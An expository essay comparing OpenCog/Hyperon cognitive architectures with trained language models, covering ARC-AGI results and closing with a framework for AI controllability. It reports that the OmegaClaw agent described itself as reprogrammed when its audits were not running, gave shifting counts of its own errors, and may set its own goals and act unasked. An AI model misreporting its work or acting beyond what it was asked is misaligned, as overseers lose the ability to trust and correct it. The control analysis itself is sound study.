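PLN began as an attempt to fit the main ideas of NARS, Pei Wang's logic for reasoning from scarce evidence, into probability theory. According to *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), PLN's designers wanted it to behave roughly like NARS when there was little evidence and more like standard Bayesian statistics when there was plenty. The paper also reports that the two logics often give similar values for strength multiplied by confidence when the background probabilities (here, how common crowded and slow corridors are) are highly uncertain. This agreement is reassuring about the formulas, but it does not test whether either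 logic draws good conclusions about the world.

### An economy of attention

The canteen example gave PLN exactly the premises it needed. In a large Atomspace, "near the canteen" might have a hundred links, to Atoms such as tiled floors, the ground floor and the smell of soup, and each of those Atoms might have a hundred more. At that rate there are 10,000 chains of two steps and a million of three. PLN cannot try them all, so something has to select which chains it tries.

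OpenCog leaves this choice to *Economic Attention Allocation* (ECAN), which treats importance as a currency in limited supply. Each Atom has a short-term importance, which affects whether other processes work on it now, and a long-term importance, which affects whether the system keeps it in memory. An Atom gains importance when a process uses it and loses some as "rent" while it stays in focus. Importance also spreads along links, so a question about the canteen raises the importance of whatever the Atomspace connects with the canteen. Atoms that no process uses gradually lose importance and drop out of focus.

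In a much simplified version for the robot, the question gives importance to "near the canteen", which passes 20 units of importance to "crowded" and 12 to "tiled floor". The threshold for entering focus is 15, so only "crowded" enters, and PLN reasons as described above.

Suppose the robot has spent the morning helping the cleaners, and "tiled floor" has 10 units left over. This brings its total to 22, ahead of "crowded". If PLN has time for only one chain and starts with the most important Atom, it will reason from "tiled floor". Say that 90% of corridors near the canteen have tiled floors, as do 40% of all corridors, and that half of the tiled corridors are slow. The deduction rule then puts the chance that a corridor near the canteen is slow at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.52. That is lower than the 60% chance for the only other route.

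| | Ordinary morning | Morning with the cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of "crowded" | 20 | 20 |
| Importance of "tiled floor" | 12 | 22 |
| PLN reasons from | Crowding | Tiles |
| Estimated chance that the canteen route is slow | 78% | 52% |
| Route the robot takes | The other one | Past the canteen |

In both columns, the robot has the same knowledge about corridors and PLN makes no mistake. The robot changes its route because of what it was doing earlier in the day. With more time, PLN would find both chains and combine them, so the effect should be weaker. What Soar retrieves from semantic memory also depends partly on recent use. But Soar fires every rule that matches its working memory, so importance never decides which of those rules run.

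### Evolving small programs

Suppose PLN's confidence is too low for the robot to act on. PLN cannot do much about this by itself, because more deductions from the same weak premises will not add evidence. But the robot also has a log of 200 past trips, which OpenCog can analyze with a different kind of algorithm.

Evolutionary program learning generates many small programs, keeps the ones that work best, varies and recombines them, and repeats. In OpenCog, a component named MOSES did this. In this example, each program is a rule for labelling a trip as slow or not slow, and the algorithm scores it against the log. "Near the canteen" might label 70% of the trips correctly and "between twelve and two" 68%. After some generations, "near the canteen, between twelve and two, on a weekday" might reach 90%. The score also penalises long programs, because a long enough program could memorise the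 log.

The winning program goes into the Atomspace as a new Atom. PLN can then use "weekday lunchtime trip past the canteen" as a premise supported by observations, and importance can spread to it the next time the question comes up. PLN can also speed up the search for programs. If it has already inferred that crowding matters, the search can start with conditions related to crowding.

The designers call this exchange cognitive synergy. Evolutionary search is good at finding a pattern in many cases but has no information beyond those cases. Logic can apply a conclusion to a new situation, but it needs premises. The shared store lets each method use the other's results without a special interface.

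The canteen story, though, illustrates the design rather than recording what a working system did. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defined mathematically what it would mean for one process to get another unstuck, but acknowledged that OpenCog's processes did not yet follow the scheme "in any systematic way". The project planned to convert them to it in 2017 and 2018. In 2023, *OpenCog Hyperon* still described the synergies between particular processes as "suspected to be critical for achieving advanced AGI".

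By then much of the old code had fallen out of use. In June 2023 the OpenCog developer Linas Vepstas (2023) proposed on the project's mailing list that the name "OpenCog Classic" should cover "everything abandoned and obsolete", including PLN, the attention system and MOSES. But in 2024 OpenCog listed the original Atomspace on GitHub as active, stable and supported, with a different component in place of the old store of attention values.

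### Hyperon and MeTTa

Around 2020 some of OpenCog's developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch, because the old one was hard to use and did not scale. It was also far slower than modern neural-network software, which made the two awkward to combine. The new system, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk).

A MeTTa program is a piece of the graph. The interpreter runs it by searching the Atomspace for Atoms that fit a pattern and replacing them with others. Names that begin with a dollar sign are variables in this small example, which follows the pattern of one in *OpenCog Hyperon*:

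```
(= (charged Robot1) True)
(= (idle Robot1) True)
(= (available $x) (and (charged $x) (idle $x)))
(= (can_deliver $x) (available $x))
```

To evaluate `(can_deliver Robot1)`, the interpreter uses the last line to replace the expression with `(available Robot1)`. It then replaces that with the two conditions for being available, finds both in the store, and returns True. The store has nothing on Robot2, so `(can_deliver Robot2)` evaluates to the unresolved conditions, `(and (charged Robot2) (idle Robot2))`, rather than to False. The interpreter can also work backwards. Given a query for any `$x` that can deliver, it returns Robot1.

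Because these lines are Atoms like any others, a program can search, reason about and change them. It can rewrite itself completely, using MeTTa's functions for adding and removing Atoms. Alexey Potapov, one of the language's designers, gives this as a reason for not using an existing language. The system can reason about an inference rule written in MeTTa as it does about any other knowledge, which it could not do if the rule were written in Python. In principle, the evolutionary algorithm could improve PLN.

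Goertzel also had a mathematical motive. He had become convinced that reasoning, evolutionary learning and attention allocation could all be written, at least approximately, as variants of the same few operations on metagraphs. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sets out this programme. If he is right, making those operations faster will speed up every algorithm built from them.

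MeTTa code is harder to read than it looks. Adam Vandervorst, who works on the language, points out that `(= (succ $x) (S $x))` is a recognisable definition of "the next number", but if a programmer renames its symbols, it can become `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`, which appears to be about money. Programs can add such renamings while they run, so a reader has to know what each symbol means at that moment. Vandervorst also describes a developer who had used a comma to mark a pair of items. The comma later acquired a special meaning in queries, and the developer's code broke even though nobody had changed it.

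MeTTa uses "grounded" Atoms to wrap outside code, from simple arithmetic to a whole neural network. A program can call a grounded Atom but cannot search its contents from inside the graph. If Hyperon draws more of its ability from trained networks, people can read less of that ability in the Atomspace.

### PRIMUS

Hyperon is a platform on which people could build many kinds of mind, or none. Goertzel's team is working towards PRIMUS, a cognitive architecture that continues the older CogPrime design. Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* lists probabilistic logic, economic attention and evolutionary program learning among the components of PRIMUS. Newer components include predictive coding, in which a network learns by predicting its own input, and a way of finding patterns by looking for shorter descriptions of the data.

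CogPrime ran two kinds of activity at once. In goal-directed activity, the system reasoned about which actions were likely to achieve its goals in the current situation. In "ambient" activity, it spread importance, formed concepts and drew inferences without a goal driving it. Overnight, before the robot had any parcel to deliver, ambient reasoning might have linked the canteen with slow corridors. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, an unsigned summary of a project white paper, describes the same two kinds of activity in PRIMUS.

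### What exists in late 2026

The infrastructure exists and has improved a good deal. In 2023, a prototype of the distributed Atomspace held 300 million Atoms across five servers, and the developers called its response times encouraging. IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) reported that SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel heads, released an alpha version of Hyperon that November. Goertzel said then that the team had "extremely fast and scalable" versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, but that work remained.

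Descriptions of how finished Hyperon is vary. In late October, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still offered version 0.2.10 from February 2026 and listed the project as being at an "active pre-alpha stage". The release notes for TrueAGI's *PeTTa v1.0*, a separate implementation that translates MeTTa into the older language Prolog, describe it as "production-ready" and mention uses in robotics. Hammer, in *MeTTa language transpiler*, reports that PeTTa runs at least about 500 times as fast as the standard interpreter, but he also says that the standard interpreter lacks most optimisations, so the baseline was low. These are the project's own figures, and they measure how fast programs run, not how well they reason.

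OmegaClaw is the nearest thing to a Hyperon mind that people can talk to. Patrick Hammer, PeTTa's developer, began writing it as a small MeTTa version of existing agent software. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* describes a loop of about 200 lines of MeTTa that connects a language model to a symbolic memory and keeps running between conversations. Users choose the model, and the default is Anthropic's Claude. Goertzel writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that ordinary language models conduct the dialogue, with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top. The agent does not yet have sophisticated control over its inferences or a way of inventing new concepts, both of which PRIMUS is supposed to supply.

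Goertzel's main example is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick about a mathematical paper on honesty, which Goertzel had written with help from several language models. Botnick objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own false beliefs. An agent whose beliefs are kept in separate compartments may never compare them, so it needs audits on a fixed schedule. It was a good objection, and Goertzel accepted it and revised the paper. In his subtitle, he says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but when he checked a few days later, the agent reported that its new audits "aren't running in my continuous loop".

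The agent's evidence is also shaky. It first said that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but later said two. Goertzel did not ask the same language model the same questions without the Hyperon layer, so nobody can tell how much the layer contributed. He reports that OmegaClaw agents feel noticeably different from ordinary chatbots, which may be true but is only an impression.

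The project also had no way to measure progress towards general intelligence. Goertzel wrote in the summer of 2026 that he and his colleagues had noticed this while planning their next steps. They have since designed a set of tests, with a maze, a simulated laboratory, a garden for robots and several other environments. They plan to have groups of OmegaClaw agents add one PRIMUS mechanism at a time, compare the new version with the old one under matched conditions, and keep the mechanisms that help.

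One part of the plan would test cognitive synergy directly. With three mechanisms X, Y and Z, the team would run the system with none of them, with each alone, with each pair and with all three. A combined gain from X and Y larger than the sum of their separate gains would show synergy, and a smaller one would show that they interfere with each other. The experiment is sensible, and it is striking that a project founded on cognitive synergy had not yet run it at this scale. One way the plan could go wrong, Goertzel writes, is that PRIMUS's mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

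Published papers describe the design, the logic and the formal meaning of MeTTa programs. The claim that these algorithms become generally intelligent when they work together is still a hypothesis.

### Readable steps and unpredictable wholes

PLN's best feature for controlling such a system is that a person can check its reasoning. Each conclusion has premises, a rule and some numbers, so if a strength of 0.78 turns out to be wrong, an engineer can trace the error to the assumption about crowding and correct that assumption.

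Predicting which conclusions the system will reach is much harder. They depend on the importance values of many Atoms, which change constantly and reflect everything the system has recently done. Engineers could save these values and replay a decision afterwards, which would help them explain an accident, but to predict one they would have to know the values in advance.

Designers might address this by guaranteeing some Atoms a minimum importance, so that "a person is near" always stays in focus. This would probably help, but total importance is limited, so every protected Atom leaves less for the others. The guarantee would also ensure only that the system takes the person into account, whereas a Soar rule that prohibits an operator removes it whatever else the agent is processing. An OpenCog designer could add a hard rule like this outside the economy of attention, but the interacting processes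 would then no longer make that decision.

Emergence makes testing harder too. Goertzel expects that a system with all twenty of its key mechanisms might perform far better than one with any nineteen. He argues that developers can still work step by step, because a good mechanism should improve some measurement as soon as they add it. That is a fair answer for tracking progress, but it is less reassuring about safety. Tests on the nineteen-part system would be little help in predicting what the twenty-part system could do, and the full system might gain abilities that nobody had written a test for. The designers also want some goals to arise from the system's self-organisation, and someone who read only the explicit goals in the Atomspace could miss them.

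In a promotional interview, DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that a lower-level form of MeTTa makes a program's behaviour unambiguous, so that people can verify its properties before they deploy it. But MeTTa's designers also value its ability to rewrite itself. A proof about a program may not hold after the program rewrites itself, unless the proof covers every change the program could make or something checks each change first.

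OmegaClaw already has this problem on a small scale. ASI Alliance advertises "auditable proof trails" for the agent's reasoning, but warns in the same document that the agent may set its own goals, take actions nobody requested, and modify its "skills, memory, and operational logic at runtime". The Alliance strongly advises users to run the agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible. Goertzel says that he and his colleagues are gradually moving control from the language model into the Atomspace. Until they finish, even someone who understood everything in the Atomspace could explain only part of what the agent does.

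## How learning-centred systems get their abilities

The language model inside OmegaClaw got its abilities from training, as all of today's leading models did. Training is a fairly simple calculation that computers repeat an enormous number of times. Developers choose what the model learns from and what counts as doing better, but they do not write the procedures it ends up using.

### Predicting the next word

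A language model is in effect a very long formula. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. Its parameters begin as random numbers, so its first predictions are worthless.

Improving them requires an *objective*, a number that measures how well or badly the model is doing. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers usually try to lower the loss

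loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The robot took the parcel to the laboratory", and the model has processed everything except the last word. For simplicity, assume it has only five candidates (laboratory, canteen, office, lift and ward) and gives each a probability of 0.20. Its loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61.

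Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*, which calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if a number in the model went up slightly, then moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80 for the score of the right word, "laboratory", and 0.20 for the score of each wrong word. With a step size of 0.288, the score for "laboratory" goes up by 0.23 and the other four go down by 0.06 each. This raises the probability of "laboratory" to 0.25 and lowers the loss to 1.39.

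In a real network, the scores come out of many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that change are the parameters in those layers. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find the slope for each one. The rule for a parameter w is

new w = w − η × slope

where η is the step size. If raising w by 0.001 would cut the loss by 0.002, the slope is −2, and with an η of 0.01 the parameter goes up by 0.02. The computer does this for all the parameters at once, using the average slope over a large batch of text, and then goes on to the next batch.

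Training a model to predict the next token can teach it more than which words are common. To predict that "391" follows "17 × 23 =", the model could memorise that line, but there are far too many possible sums to memorise them all. Parameter settings that carry out something like multiplication give a lower loss across many sums, so gradient descent tends to move towards them, even though nobody has described multiplication to the model. However, the objective measures how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true, so where most texts repeat the same mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss.

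### Learning from reward

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name, released in September 2026, to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

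In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task and something scores them. The scorer might be a program that checks a numerical answer, a set of software tests, or another network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. In one common version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × slope of ln p(attempt)

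If the model tries a mathematics problem ten times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.3. Training then makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.7, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.3. In the simplest version, every word in an attempt gets the same weight, so if a right attempt contained two errors that cancelled out, training makes both errors more likely.

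The delivery robot in the Soar example also learned from reward, but it learned numerical values for operators that a programmer had defined, such as going slowly or turning. A language model has no such list of operators, and its attempt at a task can be any sequence of words, so reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that nobody programmed, such as checking an answer before giving it. It may also strengthen something like goals.

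### What the network has no place for

A transformer, unlike Soar, has no designated place for goals or plans. It may have no plan, or its plan may be in the reasoning it writes out or in the numbers passing between its layers.

A model can hold information in its parameters, which normally do not change after training, or in its *context window*, the text it can process at once. Keeping new information beyond the context window requires outside software. Developers call the software that feeds a model its text and carries out its actions a *harness*.

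Training might still produce good planning, and even good use of notes, but it doesn't guarantee that these abilities will be there or provide a known place to look for them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for this approach in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin".

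Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" starts from the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more computation becomes available.

AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers in the 1970s who asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out any expertise that the doctors could not put into words.

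The second is that this always helps in the short term. "Always" is surely too strong, but "usually" would do for the argument.

The third, that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and even holds progress back, is the one that matters most. Sutton has four cases:

- In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.
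- Go went the same way about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- In computer vision, deep learning displaced methods that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

He also suggests that this happens because adding knowledge takes time away from general methods and makes a program more complicated and harder to scale up.

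Chess is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the winning program, Deep Blue, also relied on plenty of human knowledge. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, describes it as an expert system that used rules and 700,000 grandmaster games as well as examining 200 million positions a second. Go is better evidence. AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and beat every earlier version.

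Sutton's fourth observation is that breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning. The observation covers more than neural networks. Deep Blue was mainly a search program, so a symbolic program that made good use of more computation would fit it too.

Soar's memories and decision cycle are not knowledge about a subject such as chess or infections, and they stay the same for every task. Hand-written Soar rules are much closer to what Sutton criticises. But he also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. "Building in how we think we think", he writes, "does not work in the long run", and building that in is a fair description of what the designers of cognitive architectures do. They could answer that their agents will also discover most of what they need, but then the learning has to work at scale,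 and Laird himself concludes that Soar agents cannot yet get far without close human guidance.

The essay's obvious weakness is that it generalises from four cases Sutton chose and does not count the times researchers scaled up a general method without making progress. It gives good reason to bet against hand-written knowledge, but it does not prove that a particular design will fail.

### Replies from defenders of design

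The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human design elsewhere rather than removing it. The image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also chose each network's structure, assembled and labelled its training data, and decided how to train it. Brooks called ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He also complained that networks needed vastly more examples than people do, and that the cost of computation was becoming unsustainable.

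The complaint about cost is weaker now, because companies kept paying and the models kept improving. The example of image networks is also dated, because engineers now use transformers for images, and these have far fewer built-in assumptions about pictures. The central point is still right that a leading model is the product of thousands of human decisions about data, rewards and structure. However, most of these decisions are about how the model will learn, and Sutton wants people to make that kind of decision.

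In *A Better Lesson*, a thread on OpenCog's mailing list, Rodriguez-Labra (2020) asked what others thought of Brooks's reply. Patrick Hammer, who later wrote OmegaClaw, saw some truth on both sides. He pointed out that training beforehand works best where there is an accurate simulation to train in. Games have a perfect one, but the legged robots of the day did better with physical models that engineers had worked out. He cared more about whether a system could adapt to new circumstances while running, and he thought OpenCog's design handled this quite well.

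Jérémie Sublime argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI. He expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense and to remember problems it has met before. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three sides, on maps it had trained on, and it sometimes misjudged whether it was winning. A human beginner can cope with an unfamiliar map. The criticism was fair for a network trained on a single game, but it applies less to models pretrained on text from every field, and recent results on unfamiliar games go against it.

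Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and wrote that scaling had reached diminishing returns, large language models (LLMs) were still unreliable, and neurosymbolic systems were starting to rise. A few months later, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he wrote that scaling had not led to AGI, as he had predicted. Goertzel makes a similar claim in a recruitment post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, which describes a "post-LLM, post-scaling AGI moment". Goertzel shares Sutton's dislike of writing knowledge by hand, but they disagree about whether one general learning method is enough or several kinds of reasoning have to work together.

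Marcus and Sutton disagree partly because they use the word "scaling" differently. Marcus mostly means making the same kind of model bigger, while Sutton means any use of more computation for search and learning, which would include reinforcement learning and letting a model reason for longer. When a company improves a model in all these ways at once, each can say the result supports him.

Sutton called language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, according to *The Bitter Return*. Language models learn from human text, which records what people have already found out, while in his essay Sutton calls for agents that can make discoveries for themselves.

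### The record in 2026

Discoveries are the strongest evidence against critics of trained models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions two more famous cases: Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. No training text contained these proofs, so it is hard to maintain that the models only repeat what people have written.

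Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but they are much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, as listed by the AGI Society, include 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 59.3% on a test called Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that none of the recent models it tried met the standard it expects of staff on any task drawn from its own work.

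One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward that is easy to compute. No program can reliably score whether a research report picked out the right finding. Hammer's remark about simulations seems to apply here too.

Marcus can still say that nobody has shown a model to be generally intelligent, but his claim about diminishing returns looks much weaker after a year like this. The next large advance may still need something new. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists scaling and a change of paradigm as separate routes beyond human-level AI.

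### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The best test of Hammer's criterion, adapting while running, is a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI, the first of which François Chollet published in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so a programmer cannot write them all in beforehand, and each task gives too few examples for ordinary deep learning. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and same or different. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, often combines two or more rules in one task.

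This seems ideal for a designed system. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a recent example that uses no trained network. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A program of a few symbols that flips the grid from left to right, for instance, might account for every example. Like OpenCog's MOSES, AlexNot finds its programs by an evolutionary search that rewards accuracy and penalises length. It also has built-in pattern-matchers to suggest where to start.

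AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, for about $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger say this is on a par with the top three scores on the private tasks in 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the price. People can read all of AlexNot's reasoning. It is also fast enough that Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the two together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

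| System | How it works | ARC-AGI-2 score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC | Trained network | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Frieder's entry | Language model in a designed workflow | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 | Language model | 95.8% | Semi-private |

The sets of tasks differ, so small gaps in this table mean little, and the exact gain from adding AlexNot to NVARC is uncertain. The large gaps mean more. The highest score in *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, is GPT-6.2's 95.8%, from 17 November 2026.

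That figure calls for a little caution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the semi-private tasks have passed through companies' servers during testing and may have leaked. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that laboratories now tune their systems to this kind of puzzle. But leaks can hardly explain the winning score in the 2026 contest, which used private tasks. Faisal reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on them with a system that can run offline.

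Some contest entries had a good deal of designed structure. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several copies of a language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, which is close to what Brooks said in 2019. Like AlexNot, the system solves puzzles by writing programs, but it uses a trained network to propose them.

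Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that symbolic methods can add something to a neural system that is readable and takes little compute. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot solves particular kinds of problem and is not a full cognitive architecture, so its score is only indirect evidence of what Soar or Hyperon could do.

### The same model with a better memory

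ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a different benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with AlexNot's. It consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

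Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and only 7.78% in July, set by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model which could prove an open conjecture did so poorly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work the game out again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness began to drop the oldest moves as well.

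OpenAI ran the public games again with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the benchmark's owners later saw an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons:

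| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at any one setting is at least as striking. With its reasoning preserved, the model did almost as well with very little reasoning. In the standard harness, it scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

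GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to the maximum. This partly answers the old complaint that networks need far more examples than people. Pretraining still takes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but afterwards the model can learn a new game from less experience than most people need, without any change to its parameters.

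Astra also made symbolic structures. Its notes on the games became a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the next few moves. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the guards would go. Marcus could reasonably call this a neurosymbolic system, though it differs from what designers of cognitive architectures had in mind because the trained network wrote the symbols itself.

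Evidence is mixed on how much structure people should add around such a model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, although the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result. ARC Prize reports that more specific, hand-crafted tools made results worse for Tufa Labs, a contest team whose gains came from better underlying models and the use of images.

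These results fit together if general methods for finding things out help a model, but other people's assumptions about what it will find hold it back. Sutton made much the same distinction. His third observation may apply to the general methods too, since by September GPT-6 Astra was getting nearly every game right with little more than a memory of its own reasoning. That memory still mattered in late 2026, when, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without.

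### Why capability does not settle control

Learning-centred systems are far more capable than purely designed ones, and the most helpful designed parts are those that developers put around a trained model. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as an AGI, because ARC Prize's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Still, no purely designed system comes close to GPT-6 Astra's range of abilities.

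Sutton's lesson is about which methods are most effective, and he does not discuss whether people can understand or stop what those methods produce. A hospital might sensibly prefer a weaker robot whose decisions it can check. People can read AlexNot's programs while they are short and the puzzles are small, but this does not show that the hospital could have a more capable robot and still check its decisions. A symbolic system that solved 95% of the tasks might need programs too long for anyone to follow.

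A more immediate problem for control is that testing a model in one harness can badly underestimate what it can do in another. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in one harness, 38.3% in another and up to 95.35% in a third. Someone who had tested it only in the first would have concluded that it could barely learn an unfamiliar game, and would have missed what it could do once another developer gave it a better memory and a method.

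## What it means for an AI system to be controllable

A developer who has badly misjudged what a model can do may still be able to switch it off. People use "controllable" both for systems they can predict and for systems they can stop, and for several other things besides. A designed architecture might do better in one of these respects and a trained network in another, so it helps to separate them. Five properties cover most of what people mean:

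- A system is *predictable* if people can foretell its actions, or at least the outcomes, before it acts.
- It is *inspectable* if people can read its internal states and interpret them correctly.
- It is *verifiable* if people can prove that it has a stated property, or check every case, relative to a model of the system and its surroundings.
- It is *correctable* if people can repair its faults without causing new ones they cannot see.
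- It is *interruptible* if people can stop or override it while it runs.

Official guidance is narrower. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, deals mainly with observing a system's state, changing that state, and transferring control to a person or another outside agent. It treats controllability as important partly because AI systems can be hard to predict. On that view, being able to take over partly makes up for not knowing what a system will do.

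### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its programmers could not have listed its moves beforehand, but they knew it would try to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can be confident of arriving because you know your friend wants to get you there and drives well enough to do it.

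A forecast of the result an AI system will achieve leaves out the steps it will take to get there. Someone might correctly predict that a delivery robot will bring a parcel by noon without foreseeing that it will take a short cut through an operating theatre. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that the great majority of paths to any desirable result are unsafe or otherwise undesirable.

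The best evidence that a system is predictable is a record of forecasts written down before it acted. The forecasts should cover side effects as well as the main result, and include unfamiliar situations. They also have to be informative. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example of a chess program with 20 legal moves. Anyone can give each move a probability of 5%. Over many such positions, moves forecast at 5% will be played 5% of the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help an opponent.

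Even an excellent record is not a proof. Modern chess engines reliably beat the best human players, but people know this from the results, and nobody has derived it from the code.

### Reading a program without foreseeing its effects

A program can be short and completely readable and still surprise its readers. Here is one:

1. Start with a whole number.
2. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one.
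3. Repeat step 2 until the number is 1.

Starting from 26, the program takes 10 steps and never goes above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. This difference isn't apparent from the instructions, and the obvious way to discover it is to run the program. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, which is that for some programs there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. Running this program is harmless, but a hospital would want to know whether its robot hits people before putting it to use.

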